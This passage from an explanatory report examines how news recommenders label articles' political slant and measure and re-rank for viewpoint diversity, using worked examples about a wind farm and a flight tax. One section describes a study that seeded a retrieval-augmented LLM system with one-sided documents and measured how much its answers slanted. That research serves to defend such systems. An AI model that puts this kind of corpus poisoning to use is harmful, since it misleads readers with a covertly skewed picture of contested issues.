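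Braghieri and colleagues then trained a language model on the raters' scores and used it to label about a million articles. The average New York Times article and the average Fox News article were 0.88 points apart. But at least half of each outlet's articles were neutral or leaned the opposite way from the outlet's average. Opinion pieces were far more slanted, with 43 per cent scoring 2 or more in one direction or the other, compared with 2 per cent of other articles. When a newspaper publishes columnists from both sides, labelling by outlet therefore gives the same label to the articles that differ most.

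Outlet labels are useless within a single newspaper. All 60 articles on the flight tax come from Ingrid's newspaper, so they would all get the same label. The method suits only aggregators and social platforms, which draw on many outlets.

### Scoring an article by its readers

A score based on readers can differ between two articles in the same newspaper. Heitz, Lischka and colleagues (2022), in *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy*, devised such a score for an experimental Swiss app that combined six German-language outlets and hid which outlet each article came from.

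Participants first answered more than 20 questions on policies such as the minimum wage and the retirement age. "Yes" earned 100 points, "rather yes" 75, "rather no" 25 and "no" none, and each question counted for or against a side. The researchers added up the points and rescaled the totals to run from −1 to +1, giving each participant one score from left to right and another from conservative to liberal.

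An article's score is the weighted average of the scores of the people who read it for more than ten seconds. A like gives a reader a weight of 3, a dislike gives 0, and no reaction gives 1. Saving the article doubles the weight. Likes and dislikes count only if the reader says that the article's political content was the reason.

Here is the left–right calculation for an invented column in favour of the flight tax, with five readers.

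| Reader | Own score | Reaction | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ola | −0.6 | Liked | 3 | −1.8 |
| Siri | −0.5 | Liked and saved | 6 | −3.0 |
| Ingrid | −0.2 | None | 1 | −0.2 |
| Kari | +0.1 | Saved | 2 | +0.2 |
| Nils | +0.4 | Disliked | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 12 | −4.8 |

Dividing −4.8 by the total weight of 12 gives −0.4, so the column is moderately left-wing. Heitz and colleagues' printed formula instead divides by the number of readers, which gives −0.96. That is further left than any of the five people, and a few more likes could push the score past the end of the scale. Since they describe the score as a weighted average, their software probably divided by the total weight.

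Nils's dislike has no effect on the weighted average, even though a right-leaning reader's dislike of a column's politics is some evidence that the column leans left.

An article that nobody has read has no score. Heitz and colleagues dealt with this by assigning 60 per cent of participants to a control group that saw the newest articles first. The software could recommend an article to the other participants only after at least five people in the control group had read it. If readers' own scores typically differ from their average by 0.4, the average of five readers has a standard error of about 0.18, so an article that scores −0.1 could easily belong on the other side of the centre.

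The control group also kept the recommender from influencing the scores. If a newspaper scored articles from the clicks of readers with personalised pages, a column the recommender showed only to left-leaning subscribers would get a left-leaning score whatever its viewpoint. A publisher that copies the method therefore has to show some readers an unpersonalised page.

### What readers like and what an article says

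Heitz and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may reflect an article's readers more than its contents. They checked 100 articles by hand, 25 from each quarter of their political map, and found the topics and positions largely typical of each camp. Articles in the right-wing conservative quarter, for example, criticised immigration.

*Curation Bubbles* (Green, McCabe and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test, which scored news stories on American Twitter by the likely party of the people who shared them, using 1.6 million accounts matched to voter records. Human coders judged whether 1,000 of the stories would appeal more to Democrats or to Republicans. Their judgements correlated at 0.75 with the score for the story's own sharers and at 0.55 with the score for all sharers of the outlet's stories. The sample favoured stories for which the two scores differed, so the gap would be smaller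 for ordinary news. The coders also judged a story's appeal, which sharing reveals most directly, rather than the position it takes.

An outlet's average score can hide partisan differences between its articles. The Wall Street Journal's score was fairly central, but the stories that Republicans shared most were largely conservative opinion pieces, while those that Democrats shared most were news reports that reflected well on their party. Across all outlets, Green and colleagues found that those with the most central scores were the most likely to publish stories whose audience differed from the outlet's average. A recommender that fills its "centre" places with articles from such outlets may therefore show readers a good deal of partisan material.

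The New York Times shows the opposite problem, because its audience's politics vary much less from article to article than the articles' own politics do. On Twitter, only 5 per cent of its stories had an audience clearly different from its usual left-leaning one, though differences were hard to detect for stories with few shares. Yet Braghieri and colleagues found that at least half of its articles were neutral or leaned right. Green and colleagues point out that a reputation can sustain itself, because if Republicans avoid a newspaper they consider left-wing, its audience will lean left whatever it prints.

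When outlets with different leanings publish an identical news agency report, its slant is the same in each, but Braghieri and colleagues found that scores based on the audience differ between outlets. The Swiss app reduced this problem by hiding the outlet's name, which a newspaper's own site cannot do.

### Inferring readers' politics from what they read

Few subscribers will answer 20 questions about policy. *Constructing Political Coordinates* (Earl, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes a four-step method for inferring each reader's politics from the articles she has read.

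1. A neural network turns an article's headline and description into two sets of numbers. Training concentrates whatever helps to predict a left, centre or right label in one set and removes it from the other.
2. A reader's profile is the average of the political sets for the articles she has read, with those she liked most counting for more.
3. The software measures how far this profile is from each of nine "landmark" readers, who represent the nine political types into which the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, divides Americans. The nine distances are her coordinates.
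4. The software finds the people whose pattern of distances is most unlike hers, adds others who resemble those people, and recommends what the group liked.

The coordinates do not require two readers to have opened any of the same articles, which helps when news goes out of date within days. An article still cannot be recommended until somebody has read it.

Earl and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated readers, each with 20 past clicks from a pool of 4,000 American articles. Survey answers determined how likely each reader was to open an article. For example, a "solid liberal" has a 94 per cent chance of opening a very liberal article on abortion and a 10 per cent chance of opening a very conservative one. On a five-point scale, the recommendations were on average 1.64 points away from the reader's past articles on the same topic, compared with 1.00 for ordinary collaborative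 filtering. The simulated readers opened 41 per cent of the recommended articles, compared with 64 per cent under collaborative filtering. Earl and colleagues count the lower figure as a success because they wanted to recommend articles that a reader would not normally choose, but a publisher would see it as a drawback. The simulation cannot show whether real people would read the articles.

The test also could not reveal mistakes in the political labels. Each article had its outlet's AllSides rating, and the same ratings were used to train the network, simulate which articles readers opened and measure how diverse the results were. One simulated reader, whose earlier articles on the military came from centre and right-leaning outlets, was offered a report that an American envoy had paused talks with the Taliban after an attack on an air base. The test counted the report as left-leaning because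 of its publisher, though the headline does not lean either way.

### New stories and many parties

An outlet label is available as soon as an article appears, but a reader score takes time. A national newspaper may get thousands of clicks on a breaking story within minutes, but the Swiss method counts only clicks from people who have answered the questionnaire and see an unpersonalised page. The first readers are also likely to be the heaviest users, whose politics may differ from other readers'. By the time the score is stable, the recommender has already chosen who sees the story in its busiest hours.

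Outlet ratings are hard to use outside the United States. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) notes that AllSides's labels for foreign outlets such as the BBC and the Guardian reflect how Americans see them. In the Columbia Journalism Review's *Bias Busters* (2025), AllSides's editor in chief, Henry Brechter, called the system "too confined to the left/right binary". His company is developing a tool that would set out perhaps ten positions on each issue.

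Reader scores are easier to adapt, because researchers can write a questionnaire around a country's own parties, as Heitz and colleagues did with two axes for Switzerland. But averaging them can hide differences between readers. People in the northern districts vote for parties of both the left and the right. If they all read and like an article about exempting hospital patients from the flight tax, their scores cancel out and the article lands in the centre, as would an article that only moderates read. Storing the spread of scores along with the average would separate these two cases, but a football report that everybody reads would still look the same as the article about the patients.

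## Measuring whether a list is balanced

Even with a correct label on every article, a publisher still has to work out whether a list is balanced. Suppose Ingrid's newspaper has published 100 articles about a planned wind farm, of which 60 support it, 30 oppose it and 10 argue for building it out at sea. The recommender shows Ingrid ten of them: seven in favour, two against and one for the offshore site. Researchers measure the diversity of a list either by comparing its articles with one another or by comparing the list with something outside it, such as the candidate pool.

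### The average distance between articles

Comparing the articles with one another gives the intra-list distance. Software takes every possible pair of articles in the list, calculates how different the two are, and averages the results:

intra-list distance = sum of the distances between all pairs ÷ number of pairs

Vrijenhoek (2026), in *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations*, calls a 2011 version of this formula the closest thing recommender research has to a standard measure of diversity. She points out that it doesn't define what makes two articles different, and ignores the rest of the day's news and what the reader has already seen.

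Developers mostly compare the articles' words, so columns on opposite sides of the wind farm debate count as near-duplicates, as they do in content-based filtering. On a scale from 0 to 1, three such columns might be only 0.2 apart, while a wind farm column, a recipe and a match report might be 0.9 apart. By this measure the second list is far more diverse, although it contains no debate.

A publisher could instead define the distance by position, counting 1 for two articles that take different positions and 0 for two that agree. Ingrid's list has 45 pairs, and 23 of them combine different positions, so it scores 0.51. With ten articles and three positions, the highest possible score is 0.73, for a list split four, three and three. This version measures viewpoints, but it always gives equal shares the highest score. It also gives Ingrid's list the same score as one with seven offshore articles,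 two against and one in favour. An editor who wants the list to mirror the pool, or to favour neglected views, therefore cannot use it.

### Five measures from democratic theory

In 2020 Vrijenhoek and colleagues proposed five measures that compare recommendations with something outside the list:

- **Calibration** is the distance between the recommendations and the reader's own habits, in topics and in difficulty. A score of 0 is a perfect match.
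- **Fragmentation** is the lack of overlap between the news stories shown to different readers. It is 0 if everyone sees the same stories and 1 if no two readers share any. Articles about the same event count as one story.
- **Activation** is the emotional strength of the writing, whether positive or negative, compared with that of the pool.
- **Representation** is the distance between the mix of opinions shown and a target mix.
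- **Alternative voices** is the presence of people from minority or marginalised groups, compared with their presence in the pool.

The table shows what each theory of democracy calls for. "Low" and "high" refer to the distance or amount measured, so a low calibration score means the list is close to the reader's habits.

| Measure | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
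| Calibration, topics | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration, difficulty | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation | – | Same shares as the pool | Equal shares | Inverse shares |
| Alternative voices | – | Medium | – | High |

A dash means that the measure is not central to the theory. In the 2020 text, the critical model calls for low fragmentation, so that everyone learns of the same injustices, but that cell is empty in the accompanying table.

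Alternative voices concerns who is speaking, whereas representation concerns what they say. To calculate alternative voices, software divides the share of the pool's minority mentions that reached the list by the same share for everyone else. If the pool names 100 people from minority groups and 900 others, and the list names two and eight, the result is 2 per cent divided by 0.89 per cent, or 2.25. A result above 1 means that minority groups make up a larger share of mentions in the list than in the pool, although the paper's explanation reverses this. The calculation counts every mention equally, so an article in which politicians complain about a minority raises the score as much as an interview with one of its members.

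### One list, three targets

Of the five, representation comes closest to testing whether Ingrid's list is balanced. Its formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one mix is from another:

representation = Σ p(o) × log(p(o) / q(o))

Here p(o) is the share of opinion o in the target mix, q(o) is its share in the list, and Σ means adding up the results for all the opinions. A participatory editor uses the pool as the target. With natural logarithms, the calculation for Ingrid's list is:

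1. In favour: 0.6 × log(0.6 / 0.7) = −0.09
2. Against: 0.3 × log(0.3 / 0.2) = 0.12
3. Offshore: 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.1) = 0

The total is 0.03. An opinion adds to the total if its share of the list is below its target and subtracts from it if its share is above. The total is never below 0, and a total of 0 means the list matches the targets perfectly.

For a deliberative recommender, the formula stays the same but every opinion has an equal target share. For a critical one, each opinion's target share is 1 divided by its share in the pool, rescaled so that the targets add up to 100 per cent, which gives 11, 22 and 67 per cent.

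| Theory | Target: in favour / against / offshore | Ingrid's list | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participatory | 60 / 30 / 10 | 70 / 20 / 10 | 0.03 |
| Deliberative | 33 / 33 / 33 | 70 / 20 / 10 | 0.32 |
| Critical | 11 / 22 / 67 | 70 / 20 / 10 | 1.08 |

In the invented figures, the same ten articles are nearly perfect by one theory and poor by another, so a representation score means little unless the publisher also reports its target. *Diversity of What?* (Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues, 2024) connects the choice of target to an older distinction in thinking about media diversity, between "reflection", which gives ideas room in proportion to their place in society, and "openness", which gives all ideas equal room.

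The formula is also stricter than the stated rule, which requires balance only across all recommendations together. It gives each reader a score and then averages the scores, so one-sided lists would still score very badly even if they cancel each other out in the totals.

### RADio

The 2020 measures were hard to compare because activation ran from −1 to 1 and calibration from 0 to infinity, and only fragmentation took the order of the articles into account. The Kullback–Leibler formula also divides by zero when an opinion is missing from the list. Developers avoid this by mixing a tiny part of the target distribution into the list, but the size of that part can dominate the result. If another opposing article replaced the offshore one in Ingrid's list, the distance from equal shares would rise from 0.32 to 1.32 if the target made up 1 per cent of the mix, and to 2.09 if it made up 0.1 per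 cent.

Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, replaced the five formulas with one, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the mix halfway between the list and the target.
2. Calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the list and of the target from that halfway mix, using logarithms to base 2, and average the two results.
3. Take the square root.

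The result is always between 0 and 1, and it can still be calculated when an opinion is missing because the halfway mix contains every opinion found in either distribution. If we ignore the order of the articles, Ingrid's list is 0.10 from the pool, 0.33 from equal shares and 0.58 from the inverse target. Without its offshore article, the list would be 0.46 from equal shares.

Scores from different papers are still not always comparable. Park, who audited the news app, reports the divergence without taking the square root, so Ingrid's list would score 0.11 instead of 0.33. *Democratizing News Recommenders* uses "alternative voices" to mean the difference between the frames in a list and those in the reader's history, so the measure no longer concerns who is speaking.

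RADio also gives more weight to articles near the top, since readers are less likely to reach the rest. The second article counts half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. In a list of ten, the first article carries 34 per cent of the total weight, so the order of Ingrid's ten articles strongly affects the result.

| Order of the same ten articles | Weighted mix: in favour / against / offshore | Distance from equal shares |
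|---|---|---|
| Seven in favour, two against, offshore last | 89 / 8 / 3 | 0.51 |
| Offshore first, two against, seven in favour | 37 / 28 / 34 | 0.05 |

With the offshore article on top, a list in which seven of ten articles agree looks almost perfectly balanced. This is reasonable if readers' attention falls as steeply as the weights assume. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and their colleagues chose these weights over a gentler set, common in evaluating search engines, because people open only a small fraction of the articles on a news site. With the gentler weights, the same order gives a mix of 53, 25 and 22 per cent and a distance of 0.17. A publisher could check how steeply attention falls by recording how often articles in each position appear on readers' screens. At Aftenposten, editors place the top four articles, so the recommender's first choice is not the first article readers see.

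Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024) extended *RADio* and compared it with intra-list distance on six weeks of 2019 logs from Microsoft's MSN News. Four recommenders that learn from clicks had word-based intra-list distances between 0.984 and 0.990, because almost any two news articles use mostly different words. Their RADio representation scores, measured against the pool, were between 0.12 and 0.14, while a random ranking scored 0.26. RADio therefore distinguished the four recommenders from the random ranking, but hardly from one another.

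The data behind these scores were crude. The software approximated an article's opinions by the politicians and parties it named, and classified a named person as a minority voice if it could not link the name to a Wikipedia page. Marit Hansen, the hospital patient in the invented flight-tax report, would count as a minority voice, as would a wealthy landowner without a Wikipedia page, while a member of parliament from an ethnic minority probably would not. Vrijenhoek and her co-authors call the method a large oversimplification.

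### When a greater distance means a narrower list

The random ranking was furthest from its comparison on every measure, including representation and alternative voices, where the goal under the critical model is a high score. The 2024 article rightly rejects the conclusion that a random recommender would suit critical theorists. The scores measure how far a list is from its comparison, but not in which direction. Three possible lists have the following scores when compared with the wind farm pool, again ignoring order.

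| List of articles | Distance from the pool |
|---|---|
| Equal shares of the three positions | 0.28 |
| All in favour | 0.49 |
| One in favour, two against, seven offshore | 0.58 |

A publisher that took a greater distance from the pool to mean more diversity would prefer ten articles in favour to an equal mix.

Researchers sometimes treat a larger distance from the pool as a sign of diversity. *D-RDW*, which describes a system meant to serve the deliberative model, aims for large distances because the Danish newspaper articles it uses do not mention the parties equally. Its developers also set an explicit target mix and report other measures, which gives them some protection against mistakes. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* also treats high representation scores as a sign of diverse frames, though Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron warn that the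 right direction depends on the publisher's goal. On the Danish articles, the setting that most favoured frames the reader already knew scored 0.74, while the one that pushed hardest for unfamiliar frames scored 0.71. On the Brazilian articles, the scores were 0.44 and 0.50, in the expected order. The Danish result makes little sense if distance from the pool measures diversity, but it is unsurprising if a list can move away from the pool's mix by becoming narrower.

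The 2020 version of representation avoids the problem by specifying a target and measuring the distance to it, so a lower score is always better. But the target can be a bad one. If the newspaper has neglected the offshore proposal, a list that copies the pool's 10 per cent scores a perfect 0 on the participatory version. An unpublished position has a share of zero in the pool and adds nothing to the sum. The 2024 article suggests taking the target from outside the newsroom, for example from competitors' coverage or the distribution of parties in government. A target based on parties would not help the offshore proposal if no party supports it.

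### How the grouping of opinions changes the score

To give each opinion an equal share of the list, someone has to decide how many opinions there are. Suppose an editor splits the supporters of the wind farm into those who want it for the climate and those who want it for the local income. There are now four opinions, and each gets a quarter of the list. The supporters' share rises from a third to a half, twice the opponents' share, even though the articles and people's views have not changed.

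The score of Ingrid's list also depends on how opinions are grouped. If its seven supportive articles are split into four about the climate and three about income, the list's Kullback–Leibler distance from equal shares falls from 0.32 to 0.12. If the offshore proposal is instead merged with the opponents, because both reject the current plan, there are two opinions and the distance is 0.09. A publisher could therefore improve its score by regrouping opinions without changing the articles it recommends.

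The inverse target is even more sensitive to how the editor divides the groups. If the editor splits the supporters' 60 articles into two groups of 30, each is the same size as the opponents' group. The supporters' combined target then rises from 11 to 33 per cent, so a rule meant to help the smallest camp triples the largest camp's share. A proportional target avoids this problem because the supporters get 60 per cent however the editor divides them. This is an advantage of the participatory version, but it requires accepting the pool's proportions.

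The number of categories also affects scores when nobody is trying to influence them. In the 2024 article, the average calibration score on the MSN News logs was about 0.6 with broad topics such as sport and about 0.8 with narrower ones such as American football. Scores based on three positions are therefore not comparable with scores based on 12 frames. The formula also ignores how similar the categories are. It treats two left-wing parties as no more alike than a far-left party and a far-right one, so replacing an article by a moderate opponent of the wind farm with one by a climate change denier could count as an improvement if the list had too few articles by deniers.

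### How wrong labels make a list look balanced

The calculations so far assume correct labels. The frame classifier that Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron used was right for 67 per cent of American test articles. Suppose a classifier of the wind farm articles is equally accurate, and splits its mistakes evenly between the two wrong labels, at 16.5 per cent each. The share of Ingrid's list that it labels as in favour consists of the supportive articles it gets right and the others it gets wrong:

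0.70 × 0.67 + 0.30 × 0.165 = 0.52

The same calculation gives 27 per cent against and 22 per cent offshore. On average, the 70/20/10 list appears as about 52/27/22, and its measured distance from equal shares is 0.07 instead of 0.32. The publisher would see a list close to the deliberative target even though seven of its ten articles were on one side.

When a classifier's mistakes are spread evenly across the labels, any mix of viewpoints looks closer to equal shares than it is. A classifier that guesses at random among the three labels makes every list look perfectly balanced on average, and so gives it the best possible deliberative score. The mistakes also distort comparisons with the pool, because they make both the list and the pool look closer to equal shares. The participatory score for Ingrid's list falls from 0.03 to less than 0.01.

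This may partly explain why the MSN News test found clear differences between recommenders on measures that needed only simple labels, such as topics, and no clear patterns on those that needed complicated ones. Real mistakes are also unevenly spread. The Korean stance detector missed many supportive articles, and a detector like that could make a balanced list look slanted against a proposal.

A publisher that has labelled a sample by hand can estimate the error rates and correct for them. In the example, subtracting 0.165 from each apparent share and dividing by 0.505 recovers 70, 20 and 10 per cent. The correction works for averages over thousands of lists but is nearly useless for a single list of ten, because one wrong label moves the corrected share by about 20 percentage points.

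### Whether readers notice

A diversity measure could be calculated correctly and still not match how diverse a list seems to readers. Jesse, Bauer and Jannach (2023), in *Intra-list similarity and human diversity perceptions of recommendations*, tested intra-list similarity, the opposite of intra-list distance, in several studies with more than 500 participants in all. They found that it could be a good stand-in for people's sense of diversity, depending on how the developer calculated similarity, so they recommend checking each version with users.

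Verachtert, Falk and Bauer (2026), in *Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates*, used a language model to find and remove articles that resembled others in the recommendation lists on the Dutch news site NU.nl. In a two-week experiment in January 2025, this cut intra-list similarity by 37 per cent. In March, they asked readers of the personalised page in the site's mobile app whether the list offered a rich variety. Readers of the more diverse lists gave an average of 3.48 out of 5, against 3.67 for the ordinary lists. The difference could be chance (p = 0.059), but there was no sign of the expected improvement.

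The survey was weaker than the experiment. All readers got the diverse lists in one week and the ordinary lists in the next, so other differences between the weeks could have affected the answers. Only 182 and 184 people responded, about 1.5 per cent of those asked. Verachtert and her co-authors suggest that readers notice a change of topic more than a difference between two articles on the same topic. The survey also asked about "variety" because the word "diversity" made people think of things like gender, ethnicity and political opinions, so the answers don't show whether readers notice a wider range of viewpoints.

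The 2024 article had no correct labels for checking the software used for the RADio measures, and it proposes that people, including editors, evaluate representation, activation and alternative voices. For the wind farm, researchers could give readers lists at different distances from the target and then ask which positions they had come across. If readers of the better-scoring lists could not name more positions, the score would not be measuring anything useful for deliberation.

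## Reordering a list so that it covers more viewpoints

A newspaper can publish every viewpoint on an issue and still leave some of them far down a reader's list, because the recommender ranks articles by how likely the reader is to open them. Re-ranking is a second step that reorders the selected articles to serve another aim, such as diversity. The publisher can add this step without changing the software that predicts clicks. Its effect depends on how it measures the difference between two articles.

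### Picking one article at a time

An ideal re-ranker would compare every possible list and keep the best, but there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten of the 100 articles about the wind farm. Most software therefore works greedily. It picks the best first article, then repeatedly adds the one that best complements those already chosen, and never reverses a choice.

The standard greedy method is maximal marginal relevance (MMR). Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed it for search results that repeat one another. At each step, the software picks the article with the highest score:

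score = λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the most similar article already picked

The number λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the software produces an ordinary ranking by relevance, and at 0 it ignores relevance and picks whatever least resembles the list so far. Carbonell and Goldstein wanted users to set λ themselves, starting at about 0.3 to survey a subject and then raising it to about 0.7 to concentrate on one part. Four of the five students in their pilot chose MMR over ordinary ranking for a search task.

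Suppose Ingrid has just read a report on the wind farm, and the recommender has four columns to place below it. The numbers are invented, and the similarities are based on the columns' words.

| Column | Position | Relevance | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The wind farm will cut emissions | For | 0.90 | – | – | – |
| B. Emissions must fall, so build it now | For | 0.85 | 0.9 | – | – |
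| C. The wind farm will hardly cut emissions | Against | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – |
| D. The rent will pay for a new school | For | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

With λ at 0.5, the software works as follows:

1. The list is empty, so the most relevant column, A, goes first.
2. B scores 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.5 × 0.9 = −0.025. C scores 0.05 and D scores 0.20, so D goes second.
3. B still scores −0.025 and C still scores 0.05, so C goes third and B last.

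Ranking by relevance alone would give A, B, C, D, and MMR gives A, D, C, B. MMR moves the near-duplicate, B, to the bottom and raises D, which makes a new argument about the school. But C, the only column by an opponent, is third in both lists, so if the page has room for only two columns, Ingrid sees two supporters. Column C answers column A in much the same words, so the software treats it as partly redundant.

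The publisher could instead set the similarity to 1 for two columns with the same position and 0 for two with different positions. The order becomes A, C, B, D, which puts the opponent second but the school column last, behind a near-copy of A. Averaging the two kinds of similarity gives A, C, D, B, which is probably the best list for a reader who wants to weigh reasons. Averaging requires a correct position label for every column as well as a comparison of their words.

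### Different words, same side

The example suggests that a list can be diverse in wording but one-sided in position. *Factual Yet One-Sided* tested this in systems that retrieve documents and have an LLM write an answer from them. Some news organisations now offer such systems. Noir (2025), in *EBU Neo*, describes a chatbot from the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, that answers questions using its members' news stories. The user gets one answer instead of a list, so a slanted selection of articles can slant the whole answer.

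The experiment covered 210 questions on 42 controversial topics. The researchers added accurate but one-sided documents to the collection. At the highest dose, these made up on average 19 per cent of the debate documents on each topic. The system then chose five documents for each question in one of four ways, and an LLM wrote an answer from them. Another LLM scored each answer as 1 if it supported the proposal, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. The table gives the average scores.

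| How the system chose five documents | Added documents all in favour | Added documents all against |
|---|---|---|
| The five most relevant | +0.37 | −0.33 |
| Five at random from the top 20 | +0.33 | −0.23 |
| MMR, with λ at 0.5 | +0.20 | −0.15 |
| Two for, two against and one neutral | +0.15 | +0.04 |

MMR reduced the slant. When the added documents were in favour, its result was too close to the quota's to tell which was better, but when they were against, the quota was clearly better. MMR let in slightly fewer of the added documents (0.90 per question, compared with 0.99 for the quota), yet its answers were more slanted. Keeping out some one-sided documents does not ensure that the other side is included, because the remaining documents can all take the same position in different words.

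The comparison was not quite equal, because the quota method could draw on the top 50 documents when a position was missing, while MMR had only the top 20. Part of the quota's advantage may therefore come from the larger pool. A publisher could do the same by giving the re-ranker a longer list.

A quota may also help when nobody has tampered with the collection, which is closer to a newspaper's everyday situation. On the original documents, adding a quota and an instruction to weigh both sides raised the average rating for how well answers covered the arguments from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5. Ratings for accuracy barely changed. The researchers did not separate the effects of the two changes here. In the slanted collections, the instruction alone had removed far less of the slant than the quota alone.

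A newspaper would find the quota harder to apply. The software labelled the debate documents well (F1 of 0.89 on topics it had not trained on), but most of those documents took a clear side, which news articles often don't. Even with these documents, at least one of the five chosen had a wrong label for between 23 and 30 per cent of the questions. The quota also has only three categories, so an article that proposes building the wind farm out at sea would have to compete for the neutral place or count as opposing the current plan.

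### From tone to frames

Researchers had tried to build viewpoints into MMR before they could label positions reliably. In *Same, Same, but Different*, Tintarev, Sullivan and colleagues (2018) kept the formula but replaced its measure of similarity. They worked with Blendle, a Dutch news aggregator, on American articles about the 2017 tax reform. Their measure of distance between two articles combined seven features. Emotional tone counted most (25 per cent), followed by how confident the author sounded (20 per cent) and how light or grave the story was (17 per cent). Topics counted least, so that the list would stay on the subject.

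They chose tone because, in their articles, a positive tone tended to go with reasons in favour of something and a negative tone with reasons against. They chose gravity because it gave some indication of who an article was about. For example, a satire on what the tax reform meant for dog owners differed in gravity from a report on poor families. But tone is an unreliable guide to position. The software would count a cheerful column and an angry column as far apart even if both favoured the reform.

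Tintarev and colleagues tested the method on 386 articles and measured the intra-list distance. Weights chosen by hand gave a distance of 0.41. An automatic search through 4,096 combinations of weights should have done at least as well, but it reached only 0.31, possibly because it changed the weights in coarse steps of 0.2. The distance was calculated from the articles' topics and sections, such as politics or sport, so neither figure measures diversity of viewpoints.

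In *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces*, Mulder, Inel and colleagues (2021) represented viewpoints using Entman's four functions of a frame, and tried to calculate a distance between articles for each function. Three experts in journalism and communication marked up an opinion piece and explained how they had found the functions. All three had relied on the piece's structure, with the problem at the start, causes and judgements in the middle and remedies at the end. The software also looks for each function in the corresponding part of an article.

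| Function | Where the software looks | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Title and first one or two paragraphs | The mix of topics, from a list of 1,000 that software had found in Dutch news |
| Causes | Middle paragraphs | Subject categories, such as technology |
| Moral judgement | Middle paragraphs | Positive or negative sentiment in paragraphs on similar subjects |
| Remedy | Last one or two paragraphs | Subject categories of sentences that make suggestions |

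The software uses a weighted sum of the four distances in MMR. Mulder and colleagues tested this on 214 Dutch opinion pieces about Black Lives Matter, the coronavirus, the American elections and the power of technology companies. For each piece, the software recommended three others on the same topic. Lowering λ from 1 to 0 raised the average diversity score from 0.55 to 0.79 and cut the average relevance score from 0.58 to 0.27.

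The gain in diversity is weaker evidence than it looks. The diversity score again measured the distance between topics and sections, and half of it came from the same topic model that the method used to compare problems. Mulder and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap may have raised the score.

Although the method takes its structure from a theory of frames, in practice it mostly spreads the list across subtopics. An automatic search chose the weights of its four distances to suit the diversity score, and on all four topics it gave moral judgement the smallest weight allowed, 0.1. Moral judgement is the only distance that depends on whether the writer approves of something, while the others compare subjects. If one column says that a wind farm will lower electricity prices and another says that it will raise them, both are about energy and prices, so the other three distances between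 them would be very small.

As a side effect of maximum diversity, the most frequently chosen article appeared in two to four times as many lists as before, and on most topics the lists drew on fewer publishers. This happens because the software keeps choosing articles that resemble nothing else in the collection. For the wind farm topic, that might be a historian's essay on Dutch windmills. Mulder and colleagues suggest watching the variety of publishers as well as content. When they gave Blendle's readers lists with λ at 0, the readers opened them somewhat less often than ordinary lists.

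### Steering away from frames the reader knows

Labels for frames make it possible to use frames without reconstructing them from paragraphs. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* used the 14 general frames, such as economic or morality, in this formula:

score = relevance to the reader + λ × similarity of the article's frame to the frames the reader has opened before

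Here λ runs from −1 to 1, and negative values make the list more diverse. The software first rescales relevance and frame similarity to standard deviations above or below the average, so that they carry comparable weight. Suppose an economic column on the wind farm has a relevance of 1.0 and a frame similarity of 1.2 for Ingrid, who reads a lot about money. A column on noise and sleep has 0.3 and −0.8. With λ at 0, the economic column ranks higher, with a score of 1.0 against 0.3. At −0.4, the noise column ranks higher, with 0.62 against 0.52, and at −1 its lead grows to 1.1 against −0.2.

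Unlike MMR, this formula compares each article only with Ingrid's past reading, not with the rest of the list. It could therefore fill her page with articles about noise and health that are all new to her but all alike. It also covers every subject in the newspaper, so an article with an unfamiliar frame may be a court report instead of another angle on the wind farm. Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron, who measured a small to moderate link between frames and news sections, warn that their method may steer people away from the subjects they care about.

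They tested the formula on logs from the Brazilian site G1 and the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet. Their measure of accuracy, AUC, is the chance that the software ranks an article the reader opened above one the reader passed over, so guessing would score 50 per cent. On the Brazilian data, accuracy fell from 78.1 per cent with λ at 0 to 66.8 per cent with λ at −1. At a more moderate −0.4, accuracy was still 75.2 per cent, and the mix of frames had already made about three quarters of its total shift away from the mix in the pool. On the Danish data, accuracy started at only 61.4 per cent and fell to 56.3.

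The method could add fewer new frames for readers who had already met more of them. At the strongest diversifying setting, the lists added 1.8 new frames for the average Brazilian reader, who had met only 3.8, and 0.2 for the average Danish reader, who had already met 11.8. The frame classifier often mislabels Brazilian articles, and nobody has checked its Danish labels, so some of these new frames are probably labelling errors.

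A diversity score can also mislead the person tuning λ. In the Danish data, Representation was highest at +1, the setting that most favours familiar frames, so a developer who took a high score to mean diversity would choose that setting. The score was also higher at −0.4 (0.73) than at −1 (0.71), although −1 pushes harder for unfamiliar frames.

Calibration, which measures how far a list is from the reader's own habits, shows the same problem. It should fall when software favours familiar frames, but on the Danish data it rose from 0.63 with λ at 0 to 0.66 with λ at +1, probably because the list concentrated on a few of the reader's frames. If 40 per cent of what Ingrid reads is economic and the rest is spread over ten other frames, a list that is 90 per cent economic suits her favourite frame but matches her overall reading poorly. A developer could detect this by counting the different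 frames in each list.

### Asking a language model to reorder the list

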